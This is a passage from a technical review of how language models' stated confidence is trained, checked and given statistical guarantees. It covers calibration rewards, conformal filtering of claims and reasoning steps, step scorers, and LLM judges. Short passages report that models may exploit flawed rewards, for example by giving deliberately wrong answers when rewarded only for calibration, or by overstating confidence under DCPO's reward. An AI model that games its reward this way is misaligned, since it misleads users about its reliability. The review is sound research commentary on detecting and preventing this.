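RLCR worked less well on a newer model, Qwen3-8B. Damani and colleagues reduced its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.36 to 0.23. The reason may be that the model rarely states the low confidence it would need to learn (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*).

Reinforcement learning of this kind samples several responses to each question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. It can reward only what the model writes. Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses per question from three open-weight models, including Qwen3-8B, and found that fewer than 5% of the responses stated confidence below 50%. High confidence was as common in wrong answers as in right ones.

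The size of each adjustment also depends on how common a value already is. Let π(i) be the probability that the model states confidence value i, u(i) the average reward for that value, and J the average over all values. The pressure to state value i more often is

π(i) × (u(i) − J).

Suppose a certain kind of answer is right 30% of the time, and the model states 95% confidence in 98% of its responses and 30% in the other 2%. The training pressure toward 30% is then 0.008. If the model used the two values equally often, the pressure would be 0.106, about 13 times as strong. With eight responses per question, there is an 85% chance that the model never states 30%, and then it learns nothing about that option.

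Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, is an extra stage of training by example that comes before reinforcement learning:

1. Sample 50 responses to each question, check them, and compute the question's success rate.
2. Replace the confidence in each response with the average of that success rate and the response's own result, 1 or 0. If the model solves a question in 30 of 50 runs, the right responses get 0.8 and the wrong ones get 0.3.
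3. Choose equally many responses for each confidence value from 0 to 1. Without this step, 61% of the values would be exactly 0 or 1.
4. Train the model to imitate the confidence in all the chosen responses, but the reasoning and answer only in the right ones, so that it doesn't learn to reproduce its mistakes.

The confidence values in step 2 still average to the success rate, since 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6. Every right response also gets a higher value than every wrong one, even when the question answered correctly is very hard and the one answered incorrectly is very easy.

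Starting RLCR from this stage lowered Qwen3-8B's average ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 on eight mathematics tests and from 0.312 to 0.182 on eight non-mathematics tests. AUROC rose from 0.824 to 0.863 on the mathematics tests and from 0.694 to 0.713 on the others, and accuracy rose slightly. Repeating the training with three random seeds gave similar results.

CalibSFT works better as a first stage of training than on its own. It trains the model on as many low confidence values as high ones, which makes the model underconfident on easy questions. The model answered about 95% of school word problems correctly, but its ECE on them rose from 0.034 to 0.306 after CalibSFT alone. RLCR then lowered it to 0.028.

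Wang and colleagues overstate their claim that ordinary RLCR lowers average confidence without teaching the model to tell right answers from wrong ones. They base it on AUROC not improving during training, but in their final mathematics tests, RLCR without CalibSFT had an AUROC of 0.824, against 0.719 for the original model. The training figures may look worse because training discards questions that the model always or never solves, which leaves fewer easy distinctions to make. CalibSFT's examples also came from about 1.8 million checked responses that plain RLCR never used, so some of the improvement may come from this extra information about difficulty instead of the wider range of confidence values.

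### One reward or two

RLCR adds its rewards for correctness and calibration and applies the total to the whole response. Ma and colleagues argue that the two goals interfere with each other. They prove that when a model is overconfident and its confidence is higher on right answers, the change that raises accuracy fastest also tends to worsen calibration. Their method, DCPO, therefore rewards the reasoning and answer only for correctness and the stated confidence only for calibration.

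The proof supports this less strongly than it appears to. Two goals can conflict at one moment and still have a solution that satisfies both, and RLCR's average reward, p² − (q − p)², is highest at such a solution.

The experimental evidence is mixed as well. Across five mathematics tests, Ma and colleagues report 56.5% accuracy for RLCR and 60.8% for DCPO, with ECEs of 0.139 and 0.128. But their model trained only for correctness scored 60.4% when they computed its confidence from token probabilities and 57.4% when it had to state one. Having to state a confidence may explain much of RLCR's apparent loss of accuracy. The largest difference was on a 2024 competition with only 30 problems. Wang and colleagues trained the same methods side by side, with different settings, and RLCR got slightly more mathematics right than DCPO or correctness-only training.

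DCPO's reward for confidence can also favor exaggeration. It is based on the distance |q − t| between the stated confidence q and a target t, which, as in CalibSFT, mixes the question's success rate with the response's result. Suppose the mix is equal and the model has a 60% chance of being right but can't tell which of its responses are right. The target is then 0.8 with probability 0.6 and 0.3 with probability 0.4. Stating 0.6 gives an average distance of 0.24, while stating 0.8 gives 0.20, so the model does better by exaggerating. Ma and colleagues' theorem about calibration assumes a strictly proper scoring rule, which this reward is not. Their measured results were still good, so the flaw may matter little in practice, or training may stop before the model has fully exploited it.

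Finlay and colleagues keep the two targets separate by asking the model for its confidence twice. Their method, CALIBER, uses squared error to score the confidence stated before reasoning against the model's success rate on the question, and the confidence stated after the answer against whether that answer was correct. It trains the early confidence alone at first, because training everything together from the start caused difficulties. On mathematics, CALIBER gave a 7-billion-parameter model an ECE 52.5% lower than the best method that asks only once, and the model's accuracy was within 2.1 points of the best accuracy.

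Wang and colleagues' comparison suggests that the choice of reward may matter less than where training starts. Besides RLCR and DCPO, they compared CoCA, in which the model states its confidence before its answer, and ReDoubt, which first trains the model for correctness and then adjusts only its confidence. ReDoubt can safely use a version of the logarithmic score because the reward no longer affects which answer the model gives.

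| | Right, mathematics (%) | ECE, mathematics | With CalibSFT first | ECE, other tasks | With CalibSFT first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 64.2 | 0.315 | | 0.515 | |
| RLCR | 65.3 | 0.145 | 0.086 | 0.312 | 0.182 |
| DCPO | 64.7 | 0.122 | 0.104 | 0.324 | 0.173 |
| CoCA | 63.6 | 0.200 | 0.185 | 0.241 | 0.189 |
| ReDoubt | 65.6 | 0.169 | 0.143 | 0.240 | 0.189 |

On the other tasks, the average ECEs ranged from 0.240 to 0.324 without CalibSFT and from 0.173 to 0.189 with it. A fifth method, which uses a scale from 0 to 9, also ended up in the lower range. But CalibSFT lowered ECE in only 61 of the 80 combinations of method and test. For DCPO on one reading test, it raised ECE from 0.023 to 0.136, although it also raised AUROC from 0.593 to 0.759.

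Wang and colleagues also computed a trained model's confidence from the probabilities of all ten digits that could follow the decimal point, instead of using the number the model wrote. For RLCR with CalibSFT, this raised AUROC on mathematics from 0.863 to 0.877 but also raised ECE from 0.086 to 0.101. The small difference suggests that, after this training, the written number conveys most of the information in the digit probabilities, so users who can see only text lose little.

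### From small models to frontier ones

The largest model in these experiments has 30 billion parameters, and most have 7 or 8 billion. The derivation of RLCR's reward holds for a model of any size, but it shows only which behavior earns the highest reward. Training may not find that behavior, which is the problem CalibSFT is meant to address. Some frontier models probably have the same problem at the start of training. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol was about as confident on document searches as on charts, although it made far more mistakes on the searches.

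More capable models may be better at recognizing their own errors, which would help this training, but they may also be better at exploiting flaws in the reward. Damani and colleagues warn that larger models especially could learn to give deliberately wrong answers if they are rewarded for calibration alone. A reward like RLCR's removes that incentive in theory, but in practice it does so only if the grading is accurate.

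Answers are easier to grade in these experiments than in most real work. On HotpotQA, a program marked an answer correct only if it matched the key exactly, so the model learned to predict whether its wording would match, which isn't quite the same as predicting whether the answer was right. For mathematics, Damani and colleagues kept only problems with numerical answers because grading errors could destabilize training. A legal memo or a research plan has no answer key, and none of these rewards can be computed without a result c.

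The unfamiliar tasks were mostly short questions with known answers, but calibration was still poor on some of them. After CalibSFT and RLCR on mathematics, Qwen3-8B correctly answered 25% of a set of questions taken from web searches, with an ECE of 0.363. Frontier developers could train on many more subjects, so fewer questions would be so far from the training data. That might help more than a better reward, but these experiments don't test it, because the models in each were trained on a narrow range of questions.

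## What can a statistical guarantee promise?

Conformal prediction lets the user choose an error rate, such as 10%, and uses checked examples to find a threshold that keeps the average error rate at or below it. This works even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated, as long as new cases come from the same source as the checked examples. Recalibration and training instead try to make the model's confidence more accurate, and both can fail without warning on new kinds of question.

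### A threshold from ranked scores

The simplest version, split conformal prediction, goes back to work by Papadopoulos and colleagues in 2002. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe it for numerical predictions, such as how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. For a model that gives a probability to each option of a multiple-choice question, the steps are:

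1. Collect n checked questions that played no part in training the model.
2. Give each question a score that is high when the model did badly, such as 1 minus the probability it gave to the right option.
3. Choose an error rate α, sort the scores from smallest to largest, and take the one in position k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉ as the threshold. The brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new question, compute 1 minus the probability of each option, and return every option for which this is at or below the threshold.

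With 99 examples and an error rate of 10%, k = 0.9 × 100 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.85. The answer set for a new question then contains every option with a probability of at least 0.15. If the model gives the four options probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, the set contains the first two. Such sets are guaranteed to include the right option at least 90% of the time.

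The proof needs only exchangeability, which means that the new question and the 99 checked ones were equally likely to come in any order. The new question's unknown score is therefore equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are ranked together. If there are no ties, it has a 90/100 chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case it is below the threshold and the right option is in the set. For any n, the same argument shows that the chance of success is between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

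The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, but a poor model produces larger answer sets. If the probabilities are random numbers unrelated to the right answer, the sets must include each option 90% of the time to include the right one 90% of the time. With four options, that makes 3.6 options per set on average, so the user learns almost nothing. A model that reliably gives the right option a high probability can usually return a set with just one option.

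Lower error rates also require more examples. With 50 examples and a target of 1%, k = ⌈0.99 × 51⌉ = 51, but there are only 50 scores, so the threshold is infinite and every set must include all the options. A 1% target needs at least 99 checked examples.

A model writing free text has no list of options to choose from. *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2024) has the model generate answers one at a time and uses checked examples to decide when the collection is likely enough to contain an acceptable one. The user still has to work out which answer is acceptable.

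### Removing the doubtful claims

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, introduce conformal factuality, a method that returns a single text with the riskiest claims removed. A language model first splits each answer into separate claims, and the method gives each claim a confidence score. One of the scores applies sample agreement to claims by counting how many of five new answers to the same question repeat the claim.

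People then check the claims in the calibration answers. Each answer's score is the highest confidence of any false claim in it, because removing every claim up to that level leaves no errors. For example, if an answer makes four claims with confidence of 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, and only the third is false, its score is 0.6. The software ranks these scores as before to set the threshold, then deletes every claim in a new answer whose confidence is at or below that threshold. A threshold of 0.6 would remove the false claim in the example, but also the true claim with confidence of 0.2.

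With a target error rate of 10%, on average at least 90% of filtered answers will contain no false claims. The standard is strict because one wrong date makes the whole answer count as an error. But an empty answer counts as a success, so the guarantee doesn't cover how useful the remaining text is.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, which is now an old model, using 50 biography prompts, 50 questions people had typed into Google, and 50 competition mathematics problems from a set called MATH. About a quarter of the original biographies were free of errors. Filtering raised this to about 80% but removed around half of the claims. From a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, for example, it deleted his date of birth and a claim about award nominations, but kept his work for *The Globe and Mail*. On the other two sets, filtering raised the share of error-free answers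 by about 15 percentage points, removing a quarter of the claims on the Google questions and a tenth on mathematics.

The guarantee also averages over which examples happen to be in the calibration set. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their data in half, fitting the threshold on one half and testing it on the other, the share of error-free answers had a standard deviation of about 9 points. Each half had only 25 answers, so some of this spread comes from the test half. In theory, with 99 examples and a 10% target, the true error rate under one particular threshold has a standard deviation of

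√(0.9 × 0.1 / 101) = 0.03.

Someone who calibrates once could therefore easily end up with an error rate of 13% instead of 10%.

### Steps that rest on other steps

Checking claims separately works for biographies, because a person's birthplace doesn't depend on their profession. In a chain of reasoning, a later step may make no sense without an earlier one. Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, give an example in which a model has to find two unknown coordinates, p and q, of points on a line. Its solution begins:

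1. The slope is −3/2.
2. The slope is also −9/(p − 2).
3. Setting these equal gives −3/2 = −9/(p − 2).

The model finds p = 8 correctly but later makes an arithmetic mistake and gets q wrong. Filtering the claims separately removes the wrong value of q, but it also removes step 2 while keeping step 3. Every remaining claim is true, so the text passes the test of conformal factuality. But the reader can't tell what "these" refers to or where the equation comes from.

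Rubin-Toles and colleagues therefore require coherent factuality, which means that each step must follow from the steps kept before it, the question and accepted background knowledge. Their method has a language model, GPT-4o, draw a graph with an arrow from each step to the steps that depend on it. Filtering then works as follows:

1. Give every step a risk score, based on how rarely it appears in five other solutions.
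2. For a given threshold, remove the steps with a higher risk, and then every step that depends on a removed one.
3. On each checked solution, find how far the threshold can rise before the remaining steps include an error.
4. Rank these limits to choose the threshold for new solutions.

In the example, removing step 2 would also remove step 3. The risk scores can also use the graph. In one version, a step's risk partly reflects the risks of the steps that depend on it.

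On MATH, with 50 calibration examples, this method kept about 80% of the steps at 90% factuality and nearly 90% at 85% factuality. Before filtering, GPT-4's solutions had an error rate of 28%. Withholding whole solutions at random would also bring the rate down to 10%, but would keep only 0.10/0.28 = 36% of them, so the graph and risk scores help a lot. On FELM, a second set with word problems, the error rates didn't match their targets quite as well. Rubin-Toles and colleagues suggest that this may be because the graphs were wrong or because people didn't check the filtered solutions directly.

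A filter that keeps 80% of the steps can keep a smaller share of the final answers. At the 10% target, only 64% of the error-free outputs still contained a correct final answer. That is 58% of all problems (0.9 × 0.64), whereas about 72% of the original solutions had no errors. Filtering can therefore make the output less useful to someone who only wants the final answer.

A filtered solution can still serve as a starting point. Rubin-Toles and colleagues gave the remaining steps back to the model and asked it to complete the solution. These are the error rates of the new solutions:

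| Error target for the filter | No filter (%) | Steps filtered separately (%) | Steps filtered with the graph (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28 | 26.0 | 10.0 |
| 10% | 28 | 16.6 | 10.9 |
| 15% | 28 | 18.8 | 14.0 |

Coherent fragments were clearly more useful to the model, especially with the strictest filter. But the guarantee covers only the steps that pass the filter, not what the model adds to them.

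### Learning which steps to keep

The risk score doesn't affect whether the guarantee holds, but it largely determines how much text remains. Counting repetitions is a crude score because a model may rarely repeat a valid but unusual argument. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng, 2026) describes a correct 12-step solution that used Vieta's formulas, which relate an equation's coefficients to its solutions. The model seldom used this approach in its other attempts, so filtering by repetition count removed all 12 steps.

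Their method learns a score from up to 30 features, such as a step's position in the solution and how many other steps it connects to. During training, smooth approximations replace the all-or-nothing decisions to keep or remove a step, so the software can adjust the score gradually to keep more true steps. At test time, the original method of Rubin-Toles and colleagues uses the learned score, so the guarantee still holds. In the Vieta example, the method with the learned score kept 9 of the 12 steps.

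On 202 MATH problems solved by GPT-5-mini, the learned score met error targets from 5% to 8% and kept 60% to 105% more steps than the old score. The paper's headline improvement of 141% comes from a 3% target, which the method narrowly missed. At that target, it kept 1.76 of an average 7.3 steps per problem, compared with 0.73 for the old score, so it still removed about three quarters of the steps. At targets of 1% and 2%, it removed everything. The advantage was less consistent on FELM, where solutions are shorter. The score may do worse on solutions that are well structured but wrong, because it relies partly on the shape of the graph, and Hittesdorf and colleagues' labelling rule for completely wrong solutions affects some of the graph features.

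In *Though Language Models Err While They Strive*, Mo, Tan and Zhang (2026) check each step of a scientific argument as the model writes it, rather than removing bad steps from finished text. If a step fails, for example by violating conservation of energy, the model writes a replacement that builds on the accepted steps. In principle, rewriting doesn't affect the guarantee, provided the checked examples went through the same process.

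Mo and colleagues report that, with a 10% error target, 91.7% of their method's output on a set of physics problems was scientifically valid, compared with 82.1% for DeepSeek-R1. Their evidence calls for caution. They say their method is consistently more accurate than recent reasoning models, but in their table it scores 48.9% on MATH and DeepSeek-R1 scores 71.2%. Parts of the paper also repeat Rubin-Toles and colleagues' text word for word, including a description of trying to draw graphs for biographies, so it is hard to tell which experiments are new.

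### Accepting whole answers

Some uses need a single complete answer. With selective answering, the system accepts answers above a confidence threshold and sends the rest to a person. The user then cares about the error rate among accepted answers, which the ranking argument doesn't control. That rate can even rise with the threshold: if a model is most confident on a group of questions it gets wrong, a stricter threshold removes right answers and keeps the mistakes.

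Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, solve this by treating every possible threshold as a hypothesis to test. The user chooses the highest acceptable error rate, α, and the acceptable chance δ that the guarantee fails. For selective answering, the procedure can run as follows:

1. List the thresholds from strictest to loosest before looking at the checked answers.
2. For the strictest threshold, suppose that the true error rate among accepted answers is above α. Compute a p-value, which is an upper limit on the chance of seeing so few errors if that were the case.
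3. If the p-value is at most δ, approve the threshold and test the next one. Stop at the first failure.
4. Use the loosest approved threshold.

The true error rate at the chosen threshold is no higher than α with probability at least 1 − δ. For someone who calibrates only once, this is more useful than a guarantee that holds on average over calibration sets. The theory assumes that the checked answers are independent draws from the same source as the new ones.

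Suppose 300 checked answers clear a threshold and all of them are right. A model with a 1% error rate has only about a 5% chance of getting all 300 right (0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049), and a model with a higher error rate has an even smaller chance. The p-value for a 1% limit is therefore just under 0.05, so the user can say with 95% confidence that the true error rate is at most about 1%. The exact limit ε solves (1 − ε)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives 0.99%.

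The 300 answers must all be ones the threshold accepts. If it accepts 40% of all answers, someone has to prepare and check about 750 to get 300. One mistake among the 300 raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%, and bringing it back to 1% takes a total of 473 accepted answers with no further mistakes.

If the user tried 20 thresholds and picked whichever looked best, each would have its own chance of passing by luck. The simplest correction divides δ by 20, and a threshold would then need 597 right answers in a row to pass. Testing the thresholds in a fixed order and stopping at the first failure makes this correction unnecessary. However, the procedure may stop too early, because it starts with the strictest threshold, which accepts the fewest answers. If only 100 answers clear that threshold, the p-value is 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37 even if all of them are right, and the procedure never reaches a looser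 threshold that might have passed. Angelopoulos and colleagues also allow the procedure to start from several thresholds, with δ divided among them.

The procedure withholds more answers when confidence discriminates poorly between right and wrong ones. If a model is right 90% of the time and states 95% confidence in everything, the error rate is 10% at any threshold that accepts its answers. With a 1% target, the procedure will almost certainly approve no threshold. The guarantee still holds in that case, but every answer goes to a person and the model saves no work.

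### An average over all cases

A 90% guarantee describes the average over many answers, so a particular answer can have a lower chance of being free of errors. Barber and colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses a method with a 95% guarantee to predict how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. If 5% of patients are under 25, the method could be wrong for all of them and still meet the guarantee, as long as it is right for everyone else.

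Barber and colleagues restate a proof that no method can give a useful 95% guarantee for every individual, given everything the doctor knows about them, without assumptions about how patients differ. When the data include continuous measurements, such as weight, hardly any patient matches an earlier one exactly. The data then can't rule out an unusual reaction in people with exactly this combination of traits. A method that guarantees 95% whatever the truth may be can allow for such reactions only by giving ranges of infinite average length. Prompts have the same problem, because most long prompts have never occurred before.

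Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker requirement, a 95% guarantee for every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. There is a simple way to achieve it. If a method fails for only 0.5% of all patients, then even if all the failures fall within one such group, the group's failure rate is at most

0.005 / 0.10 = 5%.

But this means making every range wide enough for a 99.5% guarantee, and Barber and colleagues proved that essentially no method can do better. This is because the guarantee must hold for every group, including strange ones that someone could put together only after seeing the results.

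### Guarantees for chosen groups

Useful guarantees are possible if the user lists the relevant groups in advance. If the groups don't overlap, the user can calibrate each one separately, but ten groups with 99 checked examples each require 990 in total. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) describes other compromises, including methods that assume the scores follow a particular kind of distribution.

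In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) apply group guarantees to claim filtering. They found that after ordinary conformal factuality, answers were much less likely to be correct when their subject was probably rare in the model's training data. An obscure person's biography could carry the same 90% label as a famous person's but be considerably less reliable. Their method varies the threshold with features of the prompt, such as its topic, so that the guarantee holds within each listed group, even if groups overlap.

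Cherian and colleagues also vary the level of the guarantee from prompt to prompt. When GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote a short paragraph on how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee required removing almost all of it, while a 63% guarantee allowed almost all of it to stay. They set each level so that at least 70% of the claims would usually survive, and show that level to the user. On medical questions, the levels ranged from 50% to 85%. Within each listed group, answers labelled 70% to 80% are then guaranteed to be free of false claims 70% to 80% of the time. This is calibration within groups, like multicalibration, except that the guarantee also averages over the choice of checked examples.

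Which version is better depends on the reader. At 63%, more than one text in three may contain a false claim, and the reader can't tell from the label which claim is false. A 90% guarantee may leave hardly any text. Better scores reduce this loss. At a fixed 90% guarantee, a score learned from four simpler ones kept 39% of the claims on average, compared with 24% for counting repetitions. These results are for a model several generations old, and newer models may make fewer mistakes that need filtering.

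### Wrong checks and new questions

A guarantee controls only the errors the checker finds. If a checker overlooks a false claim in 3% of filtered answers, a 10% guarantee allows a true error rate of up to 13%. Overlooked errors matter more at stricter targets. In the example with 300 accepted answers, one is enough to make the 1% limit wrong.

Mohri and Hashimoto found extensive errors in earlier labels from crowd workers, so they checked all the claims themselves with Google. They also counted subjective claims as true, so their guarantee protects only against false and unverifiable claims. For reasoning, the checker must also decide whether one step follows from another. Rubin-Toles and colleagues point out that this depends on the reader, because a step that is obvious to a mathematician may need to be justified to a schoolchild.

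A change in the mix of questions can break the guarantee even if every check is correct. Suppose the filter fails on 5% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones. With 80% easy questions in the calibration set, the average error rate is

0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 10%.

If people then use the system for a task with only 40% easy questions, the rate becomes

0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 20%.

Exchangeability can break when people start sending the model only the questions they can't answer themselves. Updating the model or changing the prompt can also break it, because the new scores may not resemble the old ones.

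If the new questions come in a different mix from the checked examples, weighting the examples can correct for the difference, under the same conditions as in recalibration. The threshold is then the score below which 90% of the total weight lies, with a small allowance for the new case. Weighting doesn't help with a kind of question that is missing from the checked examples.

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, adjusts the threshold during use. It makes the threshold slightly stricter after each error and slightly looser after each success, which keeps the long-run error rate near the target even as the questions change. But the method needs feedback on whether each answer was right, and errors can accumulate before the threshold has adjusted enough. Hittesdorf and colleagues note that nobody has yet worked out how to extend it to graphs of dependent steps.

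## What if the reasoning is long or no answer key exists?

A long solution can fail at any of its steps. If each of 20 steps is right with probability 0.98 and errors are independent, the whole solution is right with probability

0.98²⁰ = 0.67.

For a 20-step solution to be right 90% of the time, each step would have to be right about 99.5% of the time. Overconfidence also compounds. If each step has a 98% chance of being right, the whole solution has a 0.98²⁰ = 67% chance. Someone who thinks each step has a 99% chance will expect 0.99²⁰ = 82%, so overestimating each step by one point means overestimating the whole solution by 15 points.

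### Steps that fail together

Errors are rarely independent. Suppose a model misreads 2% of problems and gets every step of those wrong, but otherwise makes no mistakes. Then 98% of its steps are right, and so are 98% of its solutions. Now suppose it has the same step accuracy but never makes more than one mistake per 20-step solution. Then 20 × 0.02 = 40% of its solutions contain a mistake, and 60% are fully right. Every other pattern of errors gives a figure between 60% and 98%, so step accuracy is a fairly weak guide to the accuracy of whole solutions.

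Multiplying step confidences gives the exact probability that every step is right if each confidence is the probability that a step is right given that all the earlier steps were. This holds even if the steps aren't independent, so anyone who multiplies confidences should ask for that conditional probability.

A model is more likely to reach the right solution if it derives each intermediate result in two independent ways. If a step fails only when both derivations fail, the error rate per step falls to 0.02² = 0.0004 and the solution is right 99.2% of the time. In practice, the second derivation often repeats the misconception behind the first, so the gain is smaller.

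Self-correction can work in either direction. A model that catches and repairs half of its errors has an error rate of 1% per step and gets 82% of solutions fully right. But if it also spoils 2% of its right steps while checking them, the error rate becomes

0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0296,

and only 55% of solutions are fully right, fewer than with no checking at all.

### Scoring the steps

A process reward model, or step scorer, reads a partial solution and scores each step. Some estimate whether the step is correct, and others estimate the chance that a model continuing from that point will reach the right final answer. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, measured this chance by having the model finish the solution many times from the same point and taking the fraction that reached the right answer. If six of eight continuations succeed, the estimate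 is 0.75.

Compared with these estimates, the scores from two existing step scorers tended to be too high, especially for weaker models and for competition problems unlike those the scorers were trained on. One reason is that the chance of success depends on which model continues the solution, and the scorer has no information about that model.

Such errors matter when a system uses the score to decide how many attempts to make. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number needed for a chance C of at least one success is

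N = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

With C = 0.95 and a score of 0.3, the system plans 9 attempts. If the true chance is only 0.1, it needs 29, and 9 attempts will produce a right answer only 61% of the time. Park and colleagues therefore retrained the scorers to predict a range as well as a middle value. For the low end of the range, the training penalty for guessing too high is nine times the penalty for guessing too low, so the prediction falls to a value that the true chance exceeds about 90% of the time. The system uses this low estimate to decide how many attempts to make.

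*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) describes a related correction. Its scorer gives each step a score μ and a second number κ, which is higher when the scorer has more reason to trust μ. The adjusted score is

μ − 0.5 × √(μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1)).

A step with a score of 0.8 drops to 0.70 when κ is 3 but only to 0.775 when κ is 63.

A general-purpose judge can also find faulty steps. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, asked a 26-billion-parameter model built by their own company, FuturixAI, which step of a solution contained the first error. The model spreads its probability over all the steps and the option "none". On 3,400 solutions from the ProcessBench test, it had an F1 score of 0.772, compared with 0.722 for a dedicated step scorer with 7 billion parameters. F1 combines how well a model finds the first error in flawed solutions with how well it recognizes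 correct ones, and the best possible score is 1. This is a weak comparison of methods because the models differ in size. A fairer comparison is with a model of the same size and origin, which scored 0.682 when they used its ordinary token probabilities instead.

### Right answers from wrong arguments

A right final answer doesn't show that the steps were right. Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 correctly gives 1/4, but the method fails on almost any other fraction. Suppose that on a multiple-choice exam with four options, 60% of a model's arguments are sound and always lead to the right option, while the other 40% are flawed and lead to it a quarter of the time. The model gets 70% of the questions right, and one in seven of those right answers (0.10/0.70) comes from a flawed argument.

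Step scorers that learn from successful continuations have the same problem. If a model often makes a mistake and later recovers, or reaches the right number by luck, the mistaken step gets a high score. That score may accurately predict whether the final answer is right, but a mathematician who wants a valid proof needs a scorer trained on judgments of the steps themselves. Filtering dependent steps with a conformal guarantee also requires such judgments.

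### Confidence during a long task

An agent is a model that carries out a task by itself, for example by searching files, running programs and deciding what to do next. Its chance of success is defined as for a partial solution, with the record of its actions so far replacing the steps. Slight overconfidence about each action can explain large overconfidence about the final result. GPT-5.6 Sol stated 98.5% confidence in its document searches and was right 82.9% of the time. If every search had taken four independent look-ups, those figures would correspond to 99.6% and 95.4% per look-up, a gap of about four points.

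If an agent restates its confidence as it works, its calibration can be checked without an answer key. Suppose it starts by giving many tasks a 60% chance of success. An hour later, its estimates for individual tasks may have risen or fallen, but they should still average 60%. If they average 45%, at least one set of estimates is miscalibrated. Passing this check is little evidence of calibration, though, because an agent that always says 95% also passes.

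### Another model as the judge

Developers often have another language model grade work that has no answer key, such as a summary or a legal memo.

The judge may share the errors of the model it grades. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 answers right, and the judge approves 67 of those. If the judge also approves 6 of the 30 wrong answers, 92% of the approved answers are right. If it has learned many of the same false claims as the model and approves 18 of the wrong answers, only 79% are. The judge has now approved 85 answers, so if the model stated 85% confidence in every answer, it would look perfectly calibrated by the judge's grades while being overconfident by 15 points. Grading more answers with the same judge can't reveal this overconfidence.

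*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) tested how accurate a judge's stated confidence is. In one experiment, ten models judged whether 2,700 texts, such as summaries and answers to questions, were faithful to their sources. They gave each verdict with a confidence from 0 to 100. Hsiao compared a basic prompt with one that also warned the judge that it had been overconfident in the past and told it to argue for both verdicts before choosing. The table shows results for six of the ten judges. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on faithful texts and the accuracy on unfaithful texts. The calibration error is an ECE with the same number of answers in each confidence band.

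| | Calibration error, basic prompt (%) | With additions (%) | Balanced accuracy, basic prompt (%) | With additions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0 | 4.1 | 81.3 | 80.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7 | 7.6 | 82.4 | 83.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.7 | 9.1 | 81.3 | 81.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.1 | 3.3 | 80.9 | 82.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.2 | 8.1 | 81.5 | 82.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.1 | 11.2 | 83.3 | 83.0 |

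The additions lowered the calibration error of all ten judges. Nearly all of the improvement came from the warning; arguing both sides had almost no effect on calibration by itself. This suggests that the warning just lowers inflated confidence, so it could make an underconfident judge's calibration worse. Newer judges weren't better calibrated than older ones. With the additions, the five newer judges had an average calibration error of 7.9%, compared with 6.7% for the five older ones. However, the newer judges kept their accuracy under the longer prompt, while the older ones lost about two points.

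Hsiao also claims that judges' stated confidence is now a better signal than their token probabilities. The evidence for this is much narrower, because it comes from four GPT models grading summaries and concerns agreement with human ratings, not calibration. But stated confidence is often the only option, since Claude models have never returned token probabilities to users and Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.0 Pro.

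On some questions, human experts don't agree on the right verdict either. For the summaries, Hsiao reports that agreement between experts, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.80 on faithfulness to the source but only 0.40 on whether the summary picked out what was relevant. A confidence estimate of "80% likely to be relevant" then has no clear meaning until someone decides whose opinion counts.

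A calibrated judge can be good enough to train with. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using a judge's probability that each answer was right as the reward. Accuracy on a separate test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% when the reward came from the answer key. A random reward gave almost no improvement. The judge still depended indirectly on an answer key, because they calibrated it on 1,024 checked answers to similar problems. It was also about 15 times as large as the model it graded, and nobody has a judge that far ahead of a frontier model. The judge was too optimistic on problems that the small model mostly failed, where its probabilities averaged 0.28 and the true success rate was 0.17.

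### A few human checks for many machine grades

People can correct a judge's average error without grading everything themselves. The method, prediction-powered inference, comes from a 2023 paper by Angelopoulos and several colleagues. It combines many machine grades with a small random sample that both the judge and people have graded:

estimate = (average machine grade on the large set) + (average of human grade − machine grade on the small set).

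Suppose a judge approves 80% of 10,000 answers. People then grade another 400 answers drawn from the same source, which the judge has also graded. The judge approved 44 answers that people rejected and rejected 12 that people approved, so its approval rate on this sample is too high by 32/400, or 8 points. The corrected estimate is

0.80 − 0.08 = 0.72.

The uncertainty comes mostly from the small set. The difference between the two grades has a variance of 0.14 − 0.08² = 0.134, so the standard error is

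√(0.134/400 + 0.8 × 0.2/10,000) = 0.019,

and the 95% interval is 72% plus or minus 3.7 points. The 400 human grades alone would give plus or minus 4.4 points. Matching the narrower interval with human grades alone would take about 576 of them, so the judge saved roughly 176 checks.

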